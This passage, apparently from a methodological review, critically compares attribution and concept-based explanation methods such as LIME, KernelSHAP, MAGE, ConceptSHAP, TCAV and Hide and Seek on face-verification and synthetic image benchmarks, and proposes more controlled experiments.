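For 750 photographs, they measured the Euclidean distance between the embeddings before and after removing parts. For 350 pairs, they removed parts from one photograph and measured the change in the similarity score. Two networks, three sets of parts and two measures give twelve graphs, each with a random order for comparison.

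The three methods use the same parts, pooling rule and test, so this experiment controls more than most comparisons do, but it doesn't control what each method scores.

### What each method scored

The surrogate in LIME and KernelSHAP needs a single number to predict. For LIME, Doh and colleagues chose the *L1 norm* of the embedding, which is the sum of the absolute values of its 512 numbers:

$$\|f\|_1 = \sum_{m=1}^{512} |f_m|$$

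Doh, in *Faces in the Machine*, her doctoral thesis, explains that this is simple, cheap to compute and sensitive to changes in individual numbers. For KernelSHAP, they kept the 2024 approach. If $\phi_{i,m}$ is the attribution of part $i$ for number $m$, the part's score is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{512} |\phi_{i,m}|$$

*Embedding-aware Order Correlation*, or EaOC, is an adaptation of CAOC for MAGE. Like CAOC, it counts how many places a photograph moves in a ranking after a part is removed, but it ranks the photographs by the length of their embeddings, $\|f\|_2$.

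Suppose five photographs have embeddings of length 12, 11, 10.4, 10.2 and 9. If removing the eyes shortens the first embedding to 10.3, the photograph drops from first place to third, and the eyes score 2.

Each of MAGE's clusters produces a ranking of the parts. A Borda count merges these into one ranking per photograph, and a second Borda count merges the rankings across photographs.

### LIME's lead

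Doh and colleagues report the results as curves, without areas or averages, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. LIME was best for both networks and all three sets of parts. KernelSHAP was average. MAGE began poorly but overtook KernelSHAP after several removals in some graphs. All three beat the random order at some point.

The best reason to take LIME's lead seriously is that it held in all six combinations of network and parts. If the three methods were equally good and the combinations were independent, one method would win all six only about once in 243 times. The combinations aren't independent, because they use the same photographs and overlapping sets of parts, but a lucky result in one graph can't explain a lead in all six.

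Doh and colleagues' interpretation is also plausible. A ranking for a whole network should favour parts that matter in many photographs, and KernelSHAP's scores might depend too much on the photographs used to build the ranking. LIME and MAGE might carry over better to new faces if they capture more of the wider context. MAGE would start slowly because it spreads importance over several clusters that respond to different parts of the face. Removing a few of these parts together would have a large effect, which fits its late gains on KernelSHAP. The 2025 paper claims only that global-aware methods such as LIME can do better, and Doh writes in the thesis that they may be more stable.

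### Does global information explain the result?

The ranking of the methods doesn't match the amount of global information they use. LIME won but uses no more of it than KernelSHAP, and MAGE, which uses the most, had the weakest start. In the thesis, Doh calls LIME "context-aware" and reserves "globally structured" for MAGE, yet the conclusion of the same chapter again gives LIME as an example of a global-aware method. The animal tests don't settle the question either. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues reported a lead for Ms-IV over LIME, but it disappeared in their second study.

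Doh and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's average performance to the new test photographs. They argue that a local method works well on photographs similar to those it has explained, and carries over to others only if the network generalises well. But LIME's ranking went through the same steps and was tested on the same new photographs. Supporting the argument would require testing each ranking on both the old and the new photographs, and Doh and colleagues report results only for the new ones. A larger drop in performance from old to new for KernelSHAP than for LIME would support their explanation.

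They also make the separate claim that local methods may be unstable in a global analysis. A direct test would split the photographs into two halves, build a ranking from each half and compare the two. Agreement would show that the ranking is stable but wouldn't show that it is right.

The more basic limitation is that every ranking in the experiment is global. Each method used one order for all 750 photographs, and Borda count merged even KernelSHAP's local scores into a single order. The experiment therefore compares three ways of making a shared ranking. It can't show whether a shared ranking describes a particular face better than a local explanation of that face does. Ranking each test photograph by its own KernelSHAP scores might have worked better than all three.

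### When an embedding changes direction

The methods also differ in which changes to the embedding they can detect. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $(3, 4)$. Removing the eyes changes it to $(4, 3)$, and removing the mouth changes it to $(2.4, 3.2)$.

| | Eyes removed | Mouth removed | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in L1 norm (LIME's target) | 0 | 1.4 | Mouth |
| Change in length (EaOC's target) | 0 | 1.0 | Mouth |
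| Sum of absolute changes (KernelSHAP's approach) | 2.0 | 1.4 | Eyes |
| Distance moved (test on 750 photographs) | 1.41 | 1.0 | Eyes |
| Drop in cosine similarity to the original | 0.04 | 0 | Eyes |

*An invented example in which one part is removed at a time.*

Removing the eyes moves the embedding furthest, but LIME and EaOC give the eyes a score of zero because the embedding's length stays the same. Removing the mouth only shortens the embedding, which doesn't affect face verification because cosine similarity divides by length, yet LIME and EaOC would still rank the mouth first.

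This mismatch can't explain LIME's win. Of the three methods, KernelSHAP has the score closest to what the tests measure, so LIME's target should have put it at a disadvantage, though perhaps only a small one. The L1 norm can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the 512 numbers, so a part with a large effect on the norm must also have moved the embedding. LIME's target can therefore miss important parts, but it won't give a high score to a part that does nothing. In these networks, the norm may also tend to change whenever the embedding moves. Plotting the two changes against each other for each part would test this.

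The mismatch could partly explain MAGE's poor start. Another possible reason is that the first Borda count gives every cluster an equal vote, regardless of how much it affects the embedding. If nine minor clusters rank the forehead first and the eyes last, and one decisive cluster does the reverse, the forehead wins easily. That would be a problem with how MAGE combines rankings, and the poor start would then be little evidence about whether clustering finds real concepts.

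### Other explanations for LIME's lead

LIME's kernel may have suited the test because it gives more weight to nearly complete pictures, and a removal curve starts from the complete picture. In the zebra example, LIME's order did better than KernelSHAP's after one removal but worse over the whole curve. Something similar could happen with faces whenever several parts carry the same information.

Sampling noise could also have hurt KernelSHAP. According to the thesis, KernelSHAP sampled its masks, but neither account of the methods includes the number of masks. Noise is a particular problem when one adds absolute values, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If each attribution has a random error with standard deviation $s$, a part with no effect gets an average absolute attribution of about $0.80s$, and a part with a true effect of $0.5s$ gets about $0.90s$. The gap between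 them shrinks from $0.5s$ to $0.1s$, which makes them much easier to confuse. LIME has only one coefficient per part, and Doh and colleagues don't report whether they kept the signs when ranking these coefficients. If they did, LIME would avoid this problem, but any part whose removal raises the norm would rank last.

Region size is another possible explanation. Each step in the curves removes one part, whether that is the whole background or a piece of the mouth, so a method could do well by ranking large parts first. Suppose hiding the background, which covers 40% of a picture, moves the embedding by 0.30, while hiding the eyes, which cover 4%, moves it by 0.12. A test that counts parts favors putting the background first, although the eyes have four times the effect per pixel. The 2025 paper doesn't list the three rankings, so readers can't check whether LIME ranked large parts first,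 and it has no baseline that orders parts by area.

The filler could also matter, particularly if LIME's software used the same filler as the removal test and KernelSHAP's did not. In 2024, Doh and colleagues compared example maps made with black, white and random noise fillers. Black and white gave similar maps, and noise changed them more, though still modestly. They did not repeat the ranking of parts with each filler, and the 2025 paper doesn't name the filler used in the removal test.

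The paper also reports no repeated runs or error bars. This matters less for LIME's consistent lead than for the places where MAGE and KernelSHAP cross. It matters most for the finding that every method beat the random order at some point, which is very weak evidence. If the effects of the parts simply add up, a random order has about a 92% chance of rising above the average random curve somewhere with 13 parts, and about a 97% chance with 30. This happens because every curve starts at zero and ends at the same total, so an order that falls behind at one stage has to catch up at another.

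### Did the embeddings have different lengths?

EaOC works only if embeddings differ in length, but many face verification networks *normalise* their embeddings, dividing each one by its length so that all have length 1. Doh used ready-made networks from the Python library facenet-pytorch. According to its PyPI page, the library's weights came from an earlier FaceNet release. Documentation from OpenVINO (2018), a toolkit for running neural networks, describes a released FaceNet model with the same architecture, and that model's output comes from a step named "Normalize".

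This suggests that the networks may have returned normalised embeddings by default, but Doh and colleagues could have taken the embeddings before that step, and they don't say whether they did. If they took them afterwards, every photograph tied for first place in the EaOC ranking, and any movement came from rounding errors or from how the software broke ties. We could then learn nothing about MAGE from its results. MAGE does gain ground on KernelSHAP late on, which hints at a real signal, but even an arbitrary order can catch up with a mediocre one.

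LIME would be less affected, because the L1 norm of a normalised embedding can still vary between 1 and about 22.6, depending on how evenly its length is spread over the 512 numbers. This evenness has no obvious connection to which parts of a face are important, so LIME's win would be more puzzling. Printing the lengths of a few embeddings would show whether they are normalised.

### What the survey measured

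Doh and colleagues also surveyed 61 people, recruited through Instagram, Reddit and university mailing lists. Participants saw an explanation based on face parts and a LIME heatmap based on superpixels, each highlighting the five most important regions. They preferred the face parts by 78% to 12%. The 12% doesn't match the breakdown by background, in which 2% of technical and 29% of non-technical participants chose LIME. Those figures imply about 18% overall, but most people preferred the face parts either way.

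The preference is not evidence against LIME as a scoring method, because the two pictures differed in their regions, their colours and what they marked, which was similarity and dissimilarity in one and importance in the other. LIME can also score face parts, and it did so better than the other methods in the removal test. One participant who chose the heatmap objected to translating a network's methods into human terms if this made the explanation less accurate.

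The survey also shows that people can prefer an inaccurate explanation. Three small language models turned tables of similarity scores into short texts, and participants chose the style they liked best. In the example, the table gave the left side of the nose a small positive score, meaning similar, and the right cheek a small negative one, meaning dissimilar. The text by Beagle14-7B reversed both, but it was still the most popular, chosen by 43% of technical and 44% of non-technical participants.

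Half the participants preferred the set of 30 parts, mostly because it seemed more complete and precise. Doh acknowledges that the survey had no control condition, so some of the enthusiasm may reflect the novelty of a structured explanation. The sample was also young, with 72% aged 25 to 34, and some participants may have come from the researchers' own networks.

To combine local and global information in the new maps, Doh and colleagues multiply each part's effect on a pair's similarity by a weight from the shared ranking. With 13 parts, the top part gets a weight of 13 and the last gets 1. If hiding the top part lowers the similarity by 0.02 and hiding the last lowers it by 0.14, their weighted effects are 0.26 and 0.14, before any correction for area. The part with one seventh of the effect then looks almost twice as important. Weighting might help if the local measurements were very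 noisy, but hiding a part and recomputing the similarity gives the same result every time. The maps responded to changes in altered photographs, such as a fake mouth or a face mask. However, Doh and colleagues did not measure whether the weights made the maps more faithful, and neither the survey nor the removal test addressed that question.

### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled version of the experiment would take little compute for the sets with 13 parts. One could run the network on all 8,192 versions of each photograph and store the embeddings. At 1,000 pictures a second, this takes about 1.7 hours for 750 photographs, for each network and set of parts. One could then use the stored embeddings to calculate LIME's and KernelSHAP's scores without sampling noise, whatever the target, and the removal curve for any order, because each step of the curve is a stored version. Only MAGE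 needs extra runs, since it switches off some of the network's channels.

| Factor | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | LIME's kernel or KernelSHAP's | Target and pooling |
| Target | L1 norm, length, sum of absolute changes, or distance moved | Regression and pooling |
| Comparison with other photographs | EaOC or the plain change in length | Whole network, without clusters |
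| Channel clusters | MAGE's clusters or the whole network | Score and pooling |
| Pooling | Each photograph's own order, or one merged from 10, 50 or 200 photographs | Method and target |

Two baselines matter most. The first hides one part at a time, measures how far the embedding moves, and averages that distance over the photographs used for the ranking. For 13 parts and 200 photographs, this takes 2,800 runs of the network, or about three seconds. If it does as well as LIME, LIME's surrogate model adds nothing to the shared ranking. The second baseline gives each test photograph its own ordering of the parts, from KernelSHAP, LIME or the removal of single parts. Ordering the parts by area, and averaging the results of many random orders, would show how much of each result comes from size or chance.

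The stored embeddings are also enough to find the best possible order under the removal test. A computer can do this without trying all 6.2 billion or so orders of the 13 parts, by finding the best way to reach each of the 8,192 sets of hidden parts, starting from the smallest. Running this search on each test photograph gives the best individual orders, and running it on the average over the ranking photographs gives the best shared order for those photographs. The difference between their scores on the test photographs is the most that individual explanations could gain over that shared order. If the difference is tiny, a shared ranking is good enough for these faces. If it is large, even the best global method will miss much of what matters in individual photographs.

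The ranking and test photographs should show different people, because FERET contains several pictures of each person. Resampling people rather than photographs would then give valid error bars. The test should be repeated with several fillers, and the results plotted against the share of pixels removed. For pairs, it would help to analyze same-person and different-person pairs separately. It would also help to count how often a removal changes the network's decision at a fixed threshold, because a small change in similarity matters far more near the threshold than elsewhere.

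With 30 parts, one would repeat LIME and KernelSHAP with different numbers of masks. If LIME does better with 100 masks but not with 10,000, its advantage is that it copes better with noise. If it still does better with plenty of masks and the same target, the kernel is the likely cause. Evidence for global information would have to come from the rows on other photographs, clusters and pooling, which compare a method that uses many photographs with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

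## Tests in which the important concepts are known beforehand

The face experiment had no correct ranking to compare with, so it used removal curves instead. Some researchers avoid this problem by designing images so that the important concepts are known, for example by letting only certain shapes determine the labels. Others measure the effect of each concept separately and treat the result as the correct answer.

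Building the answer into the pictures determines which features are useful for the task, but a network might still rely on others. Different models can fit the same data equally well while using different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of known-answer tests for attribution methods, therefore pairs generated data with handcrafted models. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) relies on a weaker guarantee. It places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct explanation, which is reasonable as long as the scene doesn't help to predict the class.

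### Fifteen shapes, of which five matter

In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) built a test with known concepts for ConceptSHAP, their method for finding and scoring concepts. Their pictures contain up to 15 shapes in random colours, and each shape appears independently with probability one half. The network predicts 15 labels, all of which depend only on the first five shapes. Because the shapes are independent, no other shape indicates whether one of these five is present, so an accurate network has to use the ones that determine the labels.

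ConceptSHAP looks for a set of concepts that is *complete*, meaning that the concepts alone are enough to predict the labels as well as the network does. For each patch of a picture, it records how closely the activations match each concept's direction and sets weak matches to zero. A small trained network rebuilds the activations from these numbers, and the remaining layers of the original network turn them into a prediction. The completeness of a set of concepts $C$ is

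$$\eta(C) = \frac{\text{accuracy using only } C - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If the network is right 90% of the time, random guessing 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts 70% of the time, completeness is 0.75. The search adjusts the concept directions to make the predictions from the concepts more accurate. It also favours concepts that have closely matching patches and overlap little with each other.

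A concept's importance is its Shapley value, calculated with the formula used for regions but with $\eta$ in place of the network's output. This gives each concept one score for the whole dataset, so there are no per-image rankings to pool.

Suppose the correct label is "yes" when exactly one of two shapes is present. Knowing whether one particular shape is present is no better than guessing, so each shape has a completeness of 0 on its own, while the pair has a completeness of 1. Each shape therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.5. TCAV would miss both, because a step towards the first shape raises the output when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present. This gives a TCAV score of about 0.5, the same as for a meaningless concept.

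ConceptSHAP's scores measure contributions to accuracy, which can differ from effects on the model's output. Yeh and colleagues extended every film review in a set with phrases that matched a concept. Phrases for one negative concept lowered the average output from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases for another lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the second concept had the higher importance score, 0.306 against 0.280. They suggest that the second concept may help detect mildly negative reviews that the first one misses.

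Eight people judged which shapes each method had recovered. For each of the method's five concepts, they saw the ten closest patches and were asked which shape the patches had in common.

| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Automatic match with the correct shapes |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.8 | Not comparable |

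Five different shapes picked at random would include 1.7 correct ones on average, so every method beat chance, but only ConceptSHAP found all five. It had an advantage because its search uses the labels, whereas k-means and PCA use only the activations. This matters because the irrelevant shapes appear as often as the relevant ones, so a method that searches for common patterns can't tell the two apart unless the network already suppresses the irrelevant ones. ACE uses the network's output, but only to score clusters that k-means has already formed.

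The test also fixed the number of concepts at five, which nobody would know for an ordinary network. It measured which shapes each method found, but not whether the Shapley values ranked them correctly.

ConceptSHAP did much worse in the SURF comparison. The appendix of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* suggests that this is partly because ConceptSHAP learned 100 concepts for all classes together, and the comparison then kept only those with the largest Shapley values for each class. Completeness is a property of the whole set, so a subset can have very little of it, as in the example with two shapes.

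### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a known-answer test that covers LIME and several other local methods. The researchers rendered 50 species of cartoon birds from four beaks, three types of eyes, four types of feet, nine tails and six types of wings. The software can draw the same scene without, for example, the beak, so removing a part doesn't leave a grey patch. They also removed random parts from half of the training pictures and trained the networks to accept every species that has the remaining parts. Test pictures with missing parts therefore resemble the training pictures, which deals with the main objection to removal tests.

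The true importance of a part is how much the output for the bird's species drops when that part disappears. The *correctness* of an explanation is the average of $(1+\rho)/2$ over 500 test pictures, where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation between these drops and the explanation's scores for the five parts. Random scores would give a correctness of 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues also report *completeness*, which they define differently from ConceptSHAP. It is high when the parts marked as important are enough for the network to make the same prediction, removing them changes the prediction, and the explanation doesn't mark parts that have no effect.

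| Method | Completeness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input × gradient | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

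*Higher is better. Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from a late layer's channels, and RISE from the outputs for many random masks.*

LIME was among the best methods at picking out the parts that matter. Its published correctness score is zero, which here means "not defined". Hesse and colleagues treat LIME's output as a map of important and unimportant pixels and conclude that it cannot convey meaningful importance scores. But LIME calculates a coefficient for every region, so the test could have scored its ranking. LIME's overall average of about 0.3 includes the zeros and shouldn't be compared with other methods' averages.

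None of the methods ranked the parts very well. The highest correctness in the table, 0.79, corresponds to $\rho = 0.58$, and a different method scored highest on each network. For the two methods that Hesse and colleagues checked, retraining the network or using a larger test set changed correctness by up to 0.03, so differences of that size between methods mean little.

Removing one part at a time can also undervalue redundant parts, as in the zebra example. The 50 species are a random sample of 2,592 possible combinations of parts. A bird without its tail would still match a single species in about 86% of cases, and the share is higher when any other part is removed instead. A network could therefore rely on the tail and still recognise most birds without it. Exact Shapley values might then score lower because they assign importance to the tail. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their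 measure of correctness assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

One of the explanations in their study does draw on other images. It comes from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing its patches with patches from training images, called prototypes. Its correctness was 0.24, or $\rho = -0.52$, so its scores tended to rank the parts in reverse of the correct order. This is weak evidence against concepts from a dataset, because correctness depends on how one converts matching patches into part scores. Hesse and colleagues used the rectangle around each match, and 18.5% of the matched patches contained four or five parts of the bird. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) instead adds up a map of scores within each part's outline.

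Other researchers can add methods to the comparison without training new networks. *OMENN* (2024), for example, applies a newer attribution method to the VGG16 and transformer networks that Hesse and colleagues released. Their own comparison doesn't include KernelSHAP or any method that clusters activations.

### One network uses the concept, another ignores it

To know beforehand which concept mattered, Schrouff and colleagues added a second network to their experiment with red and green bars, so that one network recognised orientation and the other colour. The concept "orientation" should therefore get a high score in the first network and a neutral one in the second. They confirmed that the orientation network ignored colour by recolouring the bars, which changed its output by only about 0.001 on average.

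They used these networks to compare TCAV with *integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS), which combines TCAV's concept directions with integrated gradients. ICS follows a path from a reference point to the picture's activations and adds up the change in output due to movement in the concept's direction. In its simplest version, the reference point is the picture's activations $a$ minus some amount $\lambda$ of the concept's direction $v$. The score is then the difference in output:

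$$\text{ICS} = h(a) - h(a - \lambda v)$$

This amounts to removing a concept from the activations instead of the pixels. Each picture gets its own score, and the global score is the average.

TCAV should give an irrelevant concept a score of about 0.5, so the ideal difference between the two networks' TCAV scores is 0.5. But it usually gave irrelevant concepts 0 or 1, because TCAV counts only signs, and the network's tiny sensitivity to such a concept can have the same sign in nearly every picture. For the orientation concept, the median difference in TCAV scores was 0 in two layers and 1 in the third, and the 95% intervals ran from 0 to 1 in all three. The ICS difference has no fixed ideal but should be clearly positive. With a black picture as the reference, it was between 0.33 and 0.42.

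In a harder test, the pictures showed objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. One network recognised the objects and the other the scenes.

| Layer of ResNet-50 | TCAV, objects | TCAV, scenes | ICS, objects | ICS, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.29 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.09 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Fourth block | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Fifth block | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
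| Last layer | 0 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.92 |

*Median difference between the two networks, lowest and highest of three concepts. The ideal is 0.5 for TCAV. Higher is better for ICS.*

ICS was clearly better in the last two rows. In the fourth block, however, TCAV's medians were close to the ideal, although its intervals were wide, and ICS barely detected the objects. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that concept directions are harder to estimate in earlier layers, which have more dimensions. Adding altered copies of the example pictures improved ICS in most layers.

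ICS and TCAV use the same concept directions and pool scores over images, so comparing them tests how to score a concept rather than whether to use global information. Unlike TCAV, ICS measures the effect along a path and keeps the size of the effect. Averaging TCAV's raw sensitivities, without reducing them to signs, would show how much of the improvement comes from keeping the size alone.

The difference also appears in ordinary photographs, where the correct ranking is unknown. For basketball pictures, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey the same score of 1, whereas ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. ACE had ranked jerseys ahead of the ball, but it was explaining a different network.

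Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without an explanation, 65% with global concept scores, and 82% with both global and local scores. The local scores clearly helped, but they may have partly revealed the answer. ICS measures changes in the zebra output, so scores near zero for every concept suggest that the network did not answer "zebra". The task also favoured local information because it asked about individual pictures, many of them unusual.

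### Average effects of hiding a concept

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the true importance of concepts in ordinary photographs instead of building it in. To find how much eyeglasses matter for the class "male", for example, they blacked out the glasses in 100 pictures and averaged the drop in the network's probability for that class. They did this for 52 concept-class pairs in CelebA and 2,060 in COCO-Stuff, a collection of photographs of objects and scenes. They then correlated these averages with the global scores from several methods.

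Their own method, also called Hide and Seek, works in much the same way but doesn't need labelled regions. It uses SigLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same vector space, to find the 50 pictures that best match a concept's name and the patches that show the concept. It hides those patches with whichever of seven fillers best removes the concept, as measured by SigLIP, and averages the changes in output. It then divides this average by the standard deviation of the changes, which lowers the rank of concepts with erratic effects.

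The alternatives were TCAV and *post-hoc concept bottleneck models* (PCBMs). A PCBM is a surrogate that scores the concepts in a picture and then predicts the network's output as a weighted sum of those scores, and the weights are the global attributions.

| Method | CelebA: ResNet-18 | Transformer | ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff: ResNet-18 | Transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
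| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| PCBM, ResNet-18 concepts | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| PCBM, SigLIP concepts | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| PCBM, CLIP concepts | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

*Spearman correlation with the measured effects. CLIP is another model for pictures and text.*

Local effects pooled over images beat activation directions for every network on both datasets. The lead over TCAV was large, but the best PCBMs came close on COCO-Stuff with ConvNeXt, at 0.21 against 0.26.

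Hide and Seek had an advantage because it defines importance in nearly the same way as the test does: both hide a concept and average the drop in probability. But their correlations are surprisingly low, at 0.26 to 0.34 on COCO-Stuff. The two differ only in the pictures, the hidden patches, the filler and the division by the standard deviation, and together these differences have a large effect on the ranking. The regions in COCO-Stuff are also uncertain, because they came from detection and segmentation software rather than from people.

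TCAV may have had a further disadvantage on COCO-Stuff. Its example pictures came from a separate collection, Broden, where Tokas and colleagues found 27 concepts with unreliable labels. They dropped these concepts, but errors in the remaining labels, or differences between the two collections, could still have lowered TCAV's scores.

The choice of model for matching pictures and text mattered about as much as the choice of attribution method. Tokas and colleagues tried four such models, each with four ways of preparing the concept vectors. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.62, and three of the 16 combinations fell below TCAV's 0.32. The researchers also checked their settings against the same measured effects as in the main comparison, which probably favours their method somewhat. But Hide and Seek still led when its pictures came from two other collections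 of faces, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.46.

Because the test and the method both rely on masking, Tokas and colleagues ran another check that doesn't use the measured effects. They added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a share of the training pictures, and trained a new network for each share from 0% to 100%. The more a network relies on the block, the less it should rely on real concepts, so the average size of the concept scores should fall. Hide and Seek's scores followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant, and the PCBMs' correlations ranged from −0.84 to 0.71.

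The description of this check is inconsistent. The text reports correlations with accuracy on pictures without the block, over four shares, but the table's caption describes a gap between two accuracies, over 11 shares. The check is still useful evidence that Hide and Seek responds to what a network relies on. However, it tests the average size of the scores, so a method could pass while ranking the concepts badly. TCAV was also unlikely to pass, because it ignores the size of effects.

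### No shared test for KernelSHAP, LIME and clustering

*Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) compared SHAP and LIME against known answers, but used generated strings instead of images. SHAP did consistently better than LIME, by 26% to 49% on average in different sets of experiments. Doh and colleagues found the opposite order for faces. SHAP's scores also improved when the classifiers had more training data, while LIME's stayed about the same. The correct answers came from the generated data, so some of the errors may have come from classifiers that had not fully learned the task.

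| Test | LIME | SHAP | Clusters or directions in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen shapes | No | No | ConceptSHAP, ACE, k-means, PCA |
| FunnyBirds | Yes | No | No |
| Coloured bars and pasted objects | No | No | TCAV, ICS |
| Hide and Seek | No | No | TCAV |
| Generated strings | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these tests compares KernelSHAP, LIME and a clustering method on the same images, but FunnyBirds could be extended to do so fairly easily. Keeping or removing each of a bird's five parts gives 32 versions, so 16,000 pictures would cover all 500 test birds. From the network's outputs for these pictures, one could calculate exact Shapley values and LIME's coefficients without any filler, both for single birds and pooled over all of them. Since the outline of every part is known, one could also match clusters of activations to parts. The same outputs would show the effect of losing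 each part, the effect of having only that part, and its average effect over all orders of adding the parts, so the test wouldn't have to rely on a single definition of importance.
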